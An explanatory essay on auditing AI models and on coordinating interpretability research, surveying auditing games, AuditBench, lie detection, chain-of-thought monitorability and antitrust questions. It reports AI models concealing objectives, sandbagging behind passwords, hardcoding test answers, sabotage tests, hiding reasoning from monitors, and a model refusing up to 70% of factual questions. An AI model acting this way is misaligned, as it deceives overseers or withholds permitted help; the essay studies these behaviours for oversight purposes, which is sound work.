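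*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access is still typical of third-party evaluations. Casper and colleagues surveyed what each technique can do, but they did not measure how much more often an auditor with better access reaches the right conclusion. To measure this, researchers need models whose faults they already know, so they plant the faults themselves.

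### Auditing games

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to chase high scores from the system that graded its answers, at the expense of doing what users wanted, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The team that had only an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends prompts and receives answers, did not, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

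The result is only weak evidence for the argument of Casper and colleagues. Only one team worked without internals, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The other teams received the weights and the training data together. An auditor might identify the objective from documents in the training data without examining any activations, so the game can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

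*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, harder game in which auditors looked for models that hide their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. One team, mostly from AISI, prepared five models. Some did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others were harmless but had odd habits meant to look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging.

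In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and run deception probes on activations. They classified one model out of five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. The probes did better than the black-box methods because they correctly indicated deception in one model, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the investigators could not tell which detections were real. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two out of five correctly, while random guessing would have got two or three.

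One technique did work, though for a slightly different purpose. When the investigators trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, its full ability came back every time. Some harmless models improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This does not matter for many audits, because an auditor who wants to know how well a model can help with a cyberattack needs its best score, whether or not the model was concealing it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own, and one team of investigators is too few to yield reliable rates.

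### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent that can repeat it as often as needed. The 14 behaviours they planted in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour, and then trained each model not to confess using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

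The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and had one extra tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box:

- Text completion, which drops the chat format and asks the model to continue raw text, reached 58.0%.
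- User sampling, which has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, reached 53.2%.
- Prefilling, which forces the first words of the model's answer, reached 51.6%.

These figures come from versions in which a helper model wrote many varied inputs and gave the agent all the results. When the agent used the same three tools by itself, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

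Tools that read or changed internals gave mixed results. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on example conversations, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, the agent did between three and four percentage points worse with the tools than without them. Steering the model towards honesty was harmful overall and cut the success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

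A sparse autoencoder did help in one case, on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it could see that features for AI governance and criticism of government were active. Prefilling with a helper model found it in 15 of 16. In another case, the model secretly faked solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

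Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. An investigator may fail to draw the right conclusion even when a tool surfaces the right evidence. The results are a poor guide to how much the tools could help at their best, because Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a better investigator might have understood the clue about programming contests.

The results also do not establish that ordinary access is enough. An auditor may have to ask the developer for text completion, user sampling and prefilling, which reveal no internals but are not available in a chat window. The success of text completion also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. It found 86.6% of them in models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, probably because raw text resembles those documents, but it helped much less with models trained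 on conversations. On the hardest group of models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool, with or without access to internals, improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Access, data and compute

Auditors need data and compute as well as access to internals, and simply comparing auditors with and without access leaves these out. Goyal and colleagues varied all three together. *Access* is how far into the model the auditor can see, starting with the output and moving inward layer by layer. *Data* is the number of queries. *Compute* is the size of a small neural network that stands in for the auditor and learns to do the audit from examples. For each combination, they trained this simulated auditor 64 times and measured how well it did on cases it had not seen.

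An auditor can trade access to a model's internals for data if more data lets them do equally well with less access. If no amount of data makes up for the lost access, they need that access to do as good an audit.

**Fairness.** The simulated auditor had to estimate how far apart a model's average predictions were for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for this, each with five inputs, and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditor was reasonably large. Enlarging the auditor reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

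This is expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Suppose a model approves about half the applicants in each group. If an auditor tests 50 people from each group, the standard error of the difference in approval rates is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, or ten percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, it falls to one point. An auditor who needs that precision should ask for more queries rather than negotiate for months to get activations.

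Other questions about inputs and outputs follow the same pattern, at least for simple models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted a flaw, such as a reversed risk factor, in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed risk factor. A good investigator can explore these models quite thoroughly with queries, because 21 of their 25 inputs are yes-or-no questions, which have about two million possible combinations. Queries can't cover a language model as thoroughly, because it has 10¹⁰⁰ possible short prompts.

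Liu and Yang also found that weights added little, but they tried weights on only two models, neither of which had a planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra's description of a model explained 95.1% of the variation in the model's scores with weights and 94.7% without. Nobody tested whether weights would have exposed the flaw that queries missed.

In the manipulated-responses task, the auditor submits one applicant, but the developer secretly runs the model on a different applicant and reports that result. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more small classifiers for this task and made the substitution hard to spot by choosing a similar applicant who got the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

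When the simulated auditor saw only the reported decision, it did no better than chance, however much data or compute it had. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, access to the model's raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added 0.05. Together, these raised the average from 0.50 to about 0.69.

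Access to internals was decisive here because a "yes" or "no" output doesn't show which input produced it. Each classifier turned its five inputs into 32 numbers, then 16, then 8, then one score, losing detail along the way. The 32 numbers in the first layer are computed directly from the input, so they are the most likely to reveal that the developer used a different input.

How much access the auditor needs also depends on how careful the cheating is. When Goyal and colleagues did not match the confidence of the two responses, the raw score alone was enough to catch the substitution almost every time. An auditor who holds the weights does not need a detector, because they can run the submitted applicant through the model and compare the answers, provided that these are the weights the developer really uses. This option may be the best reason to ask for weights, but the study does not include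 it because its scale of access stops at activations.

**Lies.** The last task used four real, open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Researchers had told the models to answer truthfully or to deceive, then asked them whether simple statements were true. In one deceptive reply, Llama described Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, as "a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine". The simulated auditor saw the question and the reply, but not the instruction to lie.

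Most of the benefit of internals came from the hidden layer nearest the output. This layer added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, while each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. An auditor who has negotiated access to that layer may therefore gain little by negotiating for the rest, although results for Mistral kept improving with layers further from the output.

### How many queries is a hidden layer worth?

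The lie-detection results show how much more data an auditor needs to perform equally well with less access. On Mistral, an auditor with one hidden layer and 100 labelled transcripts reaches an AUROC of 0.849. Without the hidden layer, but with the probabilities of the words in each reply, the auditor needs about 1,000 transcripts, roughly ten times as many, to do as well. If the developer withholds the word probabilities too, the auditor reaches only 0.798 with 3,000 transcripts, and no amount of data that Goyal and colleagues tried was enough to reach 0.849.

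The exchange rate is very different for the other models:

| Model | AUROC with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts | Transcripts needed to match it with word probabilities only |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.849 | About 1,000 (AUROC 0.856) |
| Gemma 27B | 0.930 | About 3,000 (AUROC 0.932) |
| Llama 70B | 0.936 | More than 3,000 (AUROC 0.915 at 3,000) |
| Qwen 72B | 0.983 | More than 3,000 (AUROC 0.884 at 3,000) |

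A regulator who based the rules on Mistral might let developers offer auditors ten times as many queries instead of access to activations. For Qwen, this would leave the auditor much worse off. Goyal and colleagues similarly conclude that an access requirement based on one model may not suit another.

Compute was a poor substitute for access. With 3,000 transcripts, making the simulated auditor 25 times larger raised its average score from 0.829 to 0.863 when it had only the reply text. The smallest auditor scored 0.875 when it also had word probabilities. But "compute" here means only the size of one small network. A real auditor could also use compute to run thousands of AI agents that try different lines of attack, and the study did not measure how much access that could replace.

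To use 1,000 labelled transcripts, the auditor must already know which replies are lies. When nobody can tell, more queries will not make up for missing access.

### Unfamiliar lies

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same simulated auditors on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

Access to internals still helped in some of these tests. When a model falsely denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, full access raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87 on Qwen and from 0.41 to 0.68 on Mistral, but made almost no difference on Llama. In another test, models answered a multiple-choice question with a single letter, choosing a wrong answer after the user had mentioned a harmful purpose. On Llama, the auditor scored 0.57 with word probabilities, but when it could also see all the hidden layers, it scored 0.49,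 which is no better than guessing.

More information can make a detector worse if the detector learns the wrong thing from it. In the training examples, the main difference between lies and honest answers may have been that someone had told the model to lie. Hidden layers probably carry traces of that instruction, and a detector can score very well by detecting them. A model that chooses the wrong multiple-choice answer to avoid helping with a weapon has received no such instruction, so there is no trace to detect. More training data made the problem slightly worse at every hidden layer, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, as one would expect if the detector was becoming more specialised.

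An auditor looking for deception in a frontier model cares mostly about lies that nobody has labelled. The 0.67 figure is therefore more relevant than the 0.99, though even the 0.67 comes from lies that researchers deliberately provoked.

### Evidence from the wrong case

When an audit report cites evidence from a model's activations, readers still have to judge whether the conclusion depends on that evidence. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (July 2026), Yoo tested this by giving an AI auditor internal evidence from a different case.

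The auditor, a small model called Qwen 2.5 7B, read a passage from a law or policy and reported the duties it contained. Depending on the condition, the auditor also received selected sentences and notes on the passage, or labelled features and other readings from the internals of a second model, Gemma 2 2B, that had processed the passage. Yoo collected 600 reports on 60 passages across ten conditions. Reviewers then scored the reports from four of those conditions from 1 to 5.

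| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the text | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected sentences and notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

When given evidence from another case, the auditor cited it 9.65 times per report, compared with 10.13 times for the right evidence. Reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports with evidence from another case as largely correct but with serious misuse of evidence. Only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence might be weak. The auditor had understood the passage by reading it, then added citations unrelated to its conclusions.

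This does not show that internals are useless in audits of models. The meaning of a law is in its text, so it is unsurprising that another model's activations contributed little. The auditor was also a small model, and Yoo did not test whether a human expert would make the same mistake. But the experiment does show why a plausible report that cites many features and layers should not reassure anyone by itself. A commissioning body could easily repeat Yoo's control by giving the auditor some internal evidence from the wrong model and checking whether the conclusions change. If they stay the same, the real evidence probably didn't affect them either.

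### From planted faults to frontier models

None of these experiments tested outside auditors on a frontier model with a fault that arose naturally. Whether the results apply to that case depends on what caused each of them.

The results on fairness and manipulation should carry over to frontier models best, even though they come from tiny classifiers. The exact numbers will not carry over, because a network with five inputs has little in common with one that large. But the explanation holds at any size, because the average difference between two groups is always a fact about outputs and an unsupported "yes" from a dishonest developer never proves anything.

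Planted behaviours are a less certain guide, because they could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, which would make it easier to find. Taylor and colleagues say their sandbagging models may be harder to catch, because the team that made them was trying to fool the investigators. These models had also simply learned to sandbag, whereas models that reason about whether to do so might reveal it in their written reasoning.

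AuditBench's most worrying result for frontier audits is that hardly any tool helped on the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On models trained on documents, text completion still succeeded in 82.6% of runs after the stronger training. A very capable model that conceals its aims well may resemble the benchmark's hardest models more than its easiest. But auditors now have much better AI investigators than Haiku 4.5, and the benchmark cannot show whether better concealment or better investigators will matter more.

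Evidence from real frontier models comes mainly from their developers. When Anthropic suppressed Claude's internal signal that it was being tested, some misbehaviour became more common. This is the clearest example of a finding that no set of prompts could have produced. Anthropic also reports that its white-box analyses of Claude Mythos Preview included large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks for a reward. An outsider would need the transcripts as well as the model to repeat that work.

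### When to insist on internals

Auditors have the strongest case for access to internals when they need to check the developer's honesty. If a developer controls which model answers the test questions, or could alter the answers, no number of queries will show whether it is being honest. The auditor should ask to run the model directly, which can be done without taking away a copy of the weights and doesn't require any progress in interpretability.

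Auditors also have a good case for access when they want to know the most a model could do if someone misused it. The sandbagging game suggests that they need permission to fine-tune the model for this; reading activations is a weaker substitute.

Auditors can reasonably demand access to a model's activations, including permission to change them, when they want to know whether the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

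For an open-ended search for hidden aims, the evidence is more mixed, and internals should not be the first kind of access an auditor seeks. Control over how the model produces text, including prefilling and raw text completion, helped the agent in AuditBench more than any reading of internals did, and it exposes far fewer of a developer's secrets. Training data may be more useful still, although the Marks game can't separate the value of the data from that of the weights. Activations are useful here for finding leads, which the auditor then has to confirm by testing the model's behaviour.

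A lie detector built on activations justifies access to internals only if the auditor has labelled examples of the kind of lie in question, or at least tests the detector on several kinds it was not trained on. To measure error rates, differences between groups and refusals of known types of request, an auditor would usually do better to negotiate for more queries and more time than for access to internals.

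## Why should competing developers coordinate interpretability research?

The companies with the most capable models are rivals, and each studies mainly its own. The argument for coordination begins with funding: a useful interpretability method benefits every developer, so each has too little reason to pay for it alone. A finding about one model also may not hold for another, so someone has to test it there too, and only the owner can do that if the model is closed. Finally, a safeguard that costs a company money or makes its models perform worse may not last unless competitors adopt it too.

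These steps do not all support the same policy. Developers could share methods, results, model access, or staff, and a good reason to share one may not be a reason to share another.

### Would competition produce the methods anyway?

Suppose a new method would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five developers. No developer would gain by paying for it alone, but the five together would gain $10 million. If the method cost only $3 million, any of them would gain by developing it alone, so competition would produce it. But if all five worked in secret, they would spend $15 million on something that costs $3 million.

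Competition has produced some methods, and companies have released several of them for free. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the circuit-tracing method in March 2025. Two months later, the company released code that lets anyone use the method on popular open-weight models (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). It did not release the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in which it had made its most striking findings. Investors also value Goodfire at over a billion dollars, so they presumably expect interpretability to make money without any coordination.

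Secrecy is easier to document than underinvestment, because nobody can point to research that never happened. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies leave much of their work on alignment evaluations unpublished or publish it late. If developers do underinvest, long-term work is most likely to suffer. As that argument predicts, interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both shifted towards problems on which they can make progress soon, but Google DeepMind's team also had a simpler reason, which was disappointing results from sparse autoencoders.

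So the objection that competition already produces the research is partly right. It is strongest for methods that quickly pay for themselves and weakest for slow, expensive groundwork that any rival could use once it is published. In either case, this step of the argument supports sharing methods but gives a developer no reason to give competitors access to its models.

### The circuits collaboration

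In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group) and Decode published a joint account of their attempts to repeat and extend circuit tracing. Lin (2025) announced the results in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* on Neuronpedia, Decode's website for exploring model internals.

Circuit tracing starts with a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate part of a model's computation using features people can read. Researchers then run a single prompt and graph which features influenced one another and the answer. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme wrote one version of the software, EleutherAI wrote another independently, and Goodfire built its own for internal use. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that these versions reproduced many of the original findings, though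 on much smaller models.

| Question | Model | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model get from Dallas to Austin? | Gemma 2 2B | An intermediate "Texas" step, as in Claude, along with shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin |
| How does it read "Because the suspect changed the file"? | Llama 3.2 1B | Features that track where a clause ends; changing them changes how the model continues the sentence |
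| How does it complete "from the year 1711 to 17"? | GPT-2 | Several rough rules, which together look somewhat different from the mechanism in an earlier study |

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines a task in which the model is given a starting year ending in 11 and has to choose a larger number. One feature was active only when the year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers. Others promoted large numbers whatever the year was. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. Lindsey and colleagues think the transcoder itself probably explains why some features are so narrow, because its training rewards descriptions that use few features at a time.

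The disagreement over addition was sharper. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Circuit tracing found what looks like a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of numbers, and did not recover the helix. Both accounts can predict the right answer to 57 + 39, but they describe different mechanisms.

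The effect of a design choice also varied between two small models. Adding a direct "skip" connection to one kind of transcoder brought no significant benefit on GPT-2 but some on Llama 3.2 1B. A method tuned on Claude therefore may not work equally well on Gemini.

This is good evidence that findings need replication, but the collaboration did less to confirm the original results about frontier models. Lindsey and colleagues say that the behaviours and mechanisms in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku, which seemed to plan ahead. In many cases the graphs also contained too much unexplained activity for the researchers to trace the important circuits. For this kind of replication, developers need to share their methods and results in enough detail for others to repeat the work, but they do not need to share their models.

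### Do open-weight models suffice?

Open-weight models are nearly enough for developing methods. Neuronpedia lets people generate attribution graphs without their own computing infrastructure, and by August 2025 they had generated more than 7,000. Model size is also less of an obstacle than it was, since Cammarata has studied neurons in open models with up to trillions of parameters.

But researchers cannot find out by studying Gemma or Kimi whether a particular GPT model internally recognises a test. The answer may depend on how OpenAI trained the model, and only OpenAI has its activations by default. Other researchers therefore cannot replicate findings on a closed model unless its owner gives them access to its activations.

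In a less demanding arrangement, one company would publish its method, and the others would run it on their own models and publish what they find. This would show whether a result holds across frontier models without anyone handing over weights, but each company would be judging its own results. The companies could reduce this problem by agreeing on the prompts, measurements and pass marks before anyone saw a result, though outsiders would still have to trust that each company had reported everything.

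### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic made an exception in June and July 2025, though only for outputs. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies showed each other their results first to avoid major misunderstandings, then published them on the same day in August.

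Both companies worked through the public API, and each relaxed some of its models' safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. The access was black-box, meaning neither company examined the other's weights or activations. It was also slightly unequal, because Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text, whereas OpenAI (2025) printed excerpts of Claude's reasoning in its half of the findings.

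Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were as well aligned as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful projects, such as planning attacks or making drugs, and every model except o3 was somewhat prone to flattery. OpenAI found that Claude was very good at resisting attempts to extract secret instructions but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

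OpenAI reports that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched problems it was already working on. It learned more from Anthropic's stranger tests, which looked at whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour in very long conversations, because these went beyond its usual priorities. This is modest evidence that a competitor will think to test for different things.

The exercise also showed how a tester unfamiliar with a model can get misleading results. Anthropic ran some tests on OpenAI's models in software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of transcripts. In a test of covert sabotage, Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of the gap to its own setup, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns and probably put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage. Someone who saw only the scores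 might have concluded that Claude was much more inclined to sabotage.

Bowman and colleagues expect such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. They think openly releasing test materials could reach more developers and outside evaluators. This seems right for ordinary behavioural tests, which anyone with API access can then run on a rival's model. But a published method for testing internals can be used on a closed model only if the owner runs it or lets someone else do so. The argument for sharing models is therefore stronger for internals than for behaviour, even though the only major exercise so far covered behaviour alone.

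### Keeping chains of thought readable

The last part of the argument concerns safeguards that put a developer at a disadvantage if it adopts them alone. Keeping chains of thought readable is a good test case. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) urged developers to consider how their decisions affect whether a model's written reasoning stays readable. The group included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, AISI, METR and Apollo Research. They wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything.

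Their case starts from the fixed number of layers in nearly all frontier models. If a model needs a longer series of steps, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. The text therefore serves as working memory, and because models learn from human writing, people can usually understand it. Models sometimes write "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. (A model can still keep some of its reasoning out of the text, particularly on easier tasks.)

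Ordinary commercial decisions could remove this advantage. Training that rewards only correct answers may let the reasoning text drift from readable English. Training the text to look harmless may teach a model to hide its intentions. New designs could let a model reason at length in vectors instead of words. If such a design made a model 10% cheaper to run, a company that rejected it would lose customers to rivals that adopted it, and those customers would be using models with unreadable reasoning anyway.

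How hard this is to solve depends on what each company would do if the others kept their models' reasoning readable. If it would still switch to the cheaper design, the companies need an agreement with penalties. If it would keep its own models' reasoning readable as long as the others did, they mostly need a way to check on one another. Statements about slowing development suggest that at least some companies see themselves in the second position. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a July 2026 statement by leading developers about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Lawfare quotes a market-leading company that expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. Companies can make such statements without acting on them, and pausing is a much bigger sacrifice than keeping a model's reasoning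 readable.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to do three things:

- develop standard measures of how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning;
- publish the results in system cards, together with the methods and their limitations;
- take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model, for instance by going back to an earlier checkpoint if readability falls.

They accepted that a developer might reasonably give up a little readability if training the reasoning directly made a model much better aligned. They also did not recommend showing users the full reasoning, because embarrassment and legal risk could push companies to train it to look safe.

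Work on measurement followed quickly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed scores for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text includes the steps needed to reach the answer). Any capable language model can produce these scores from a published prompt, so every developer has the resources to use the method.

The record on publication and restraint is mixed. Evidence METR gathered for its June 2026 progress report suggests that developers had so far avoided two of the changes Korbak and colleagues feared: new designs that reason at length without writing the reasoning down, and training that targets how the written reasoning looks. But the written reasoning of Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra was less informative than that of earlier models.

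Anthropic and OpenAI did at least measure the problem and disclose it. Their findings don't establish whether competition caused the decline, since a more capable model may simply need to write less. But a request with no minimum standard or penalty leaves each company to decide how much readability to give up. This step of the argument supports sharing results, because a company can't tell whether its rivals are keeping an agreement without comparable measurements. It could also support an agreement on what to build, which goes well beyond sharing research.

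### Faster capabilities and common blind spots

Someone who understands how a model works may also see how to improve it. Goodfire wants to use interpretability to guide training, and a technique that removes false statements could make a product more attractive as well as safer. If developers share such insights, the least careful company gets them too. Nobody has measured how large this effect is, so it is hard to say whether it outweighs the benefit to safety.

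Keeping the research secret would not remove the effect, because the company that did the work could still use it to build a stronger model. The danger also depends on what developers share. A test for whether a model is hiding its intentions probably helps a rival less than a recipe for training on that signal. Results about particular neurons can also be dangerous because they can help people restore hazardous knowledge to a model. Shone and Dunlap partly did this by changing a few dozen neurons, so a published list of those neurons would help anyone who had the weights. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, but the list for a closed model is nearly useless to outsiders unless someone steals the weights.

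Coordination could also leave every developer with the same blind spots. Suppose five developers look for the same kind of fault, and each has a method with a 30% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2%. If all five use the same method and it fails for the same reason each time, the chance is still 30%.

The addition result shows how this could happen. Lindsey and colleagues observed that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures such as the helix. If every developer used only transcoders, they might all find lookup tables and treat the agreement as confirmation. Lindsey and colleagues discovered the discrepancy because other people had studied addition in a different way.

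This objection is a good reason not to standardise on one method too early, but it does not count against sharing results. Developers are more likely to notice a flaw in a common tool if they can compare its results with those of another method. For example, they could share a set of models with planted faults and let each team look for them using its preferred method.

### What each argument supports

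| What developers share | Why share it | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | All developers can use them, and none has to pay for all of them | Research ideas, some of which may improve products |
| Results | Others can repeat a finding or check whether a safeguard is in place | Weaknesses of particular models |
| Access to models | A competitor can check claims about a closed model | Unreleased abilities and, with enough access, clues to how the model works |
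| Staff | People who know a model can prevent mistakes in testing it | Trade secrets and product plans |

The four steps support sharing methods and results much more strongly than sharing models or staff. The best evidence for sharing staff is Anthropic's trouble with OpenAI's models, which someone from OpenAI might have fixed in an afternoon. But that kind of help doesn't require moving employees between rival companies. A neutral body could provide some of the same benefits through shared facilities or funding, without placing one company's researchers at another.

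### Would coordination break antitrust law?

Agreements between rivals are suspect under competition law, and a cartel could easily use "safety" as an excuse. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

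Joint research usually falls into the more lenient category. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) cites the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and limits damages to actual losses rather than three times that amount. The Act covers experiments and the exchange of research information, which fairly describes the circuits collaboration. It does not cover agreements to restrict output.

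*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, similarly distinguishes between companies that invest jointly in safety research while setting their own timetables and companies that agree to slow down together. A court would view the two very differently.

That difference became important in September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow the development of frontier models and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow some safety conversations. Four subscribers to AI services then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The subscribers argue that the agreement would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their complaint is about the pace of development, so even if they won, the ruling would not show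 that sharing interpretability research is illegal.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. OpenAI's policy chief also saw no need for a waiver to cover the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

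Legal uncertainty can still discourage cautious companies from collaborating. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into the subject, which the Mercatus Center welcomed. Felstead speculates that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included a debate over whether existing law was clear enough.

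One precedent is a 2014 statement by the agencies that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, as long as they left out prices, output and business plans. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would go further and create a narrow exemption for information about certain AI dangers, including loss of control. Asianet Newsable reports that the proposal has become part of the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate had not begun to debate the defence bill by early November. The exemption might well cover evidence that a particular model was hiding its intentions. It might not cover a general method for reading neurons, but developers would hardly need an exemption to share that.

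A club limited to the largest developers could also be challenged for excluding smaller competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The circuits collaboration is less open to this complaint because it released its tools to everyone.

The hardest case is an agreement to keep chains of thought readable. Publishing comparable measurements is only sharing research, but if companies promise one another not to build models that reason in vectors, they are limiting what they will sell, and a court could treat that as a restraint on output or innovation. Yet a company is least able to act alone on this issue. Developers who wanted such an agreement could request a "Business Review" from the Justice Department, which would give its view of their specific plan before they carried it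 out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting.

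## What form could shared interpretability research take?

Interpretability researchers already share tools, computers, money and expertise, and this has not required a change in antitrust law. But most researchers can share work only on open-weight models. Outsiders get access to the internals of closed frontier models mainly through private arrangements with the developers.

| Form | What is shared | Who pays | Who sets the agenda | Who may use it | Does it reach closed frontier models? |
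|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 and Neuronpedia (open tools) | Trained tools and a website for exploring them | Google, for the tools | Google chooses the models, users choose the questions | Anyone | No |
| National Deep Inference Fabric (remote facility) | Computers with large models already loaded | US government, $9 million | Users | Researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator | No |
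| Frontier Model Forum (industry body) | Grants and information about threats | Developers and philanthropies, over $10 million | The fund's managers | Successful applicants | No announced access to internals |
| Transluce (nonprofit laboratory) | Open-source tools and expertise | Donors and clients | Transluce and its clients | Anyone, for the tools | By contract |
| Goodfire (company) | Expertise and some published research | Investors and clients | Goodfire and its clients | Mainly clients | By contract |
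| AI Forge (US programme) | Grants, cloud credits and open-source results | US government, $40 million | A governing council | US universities | No announced access to internals |
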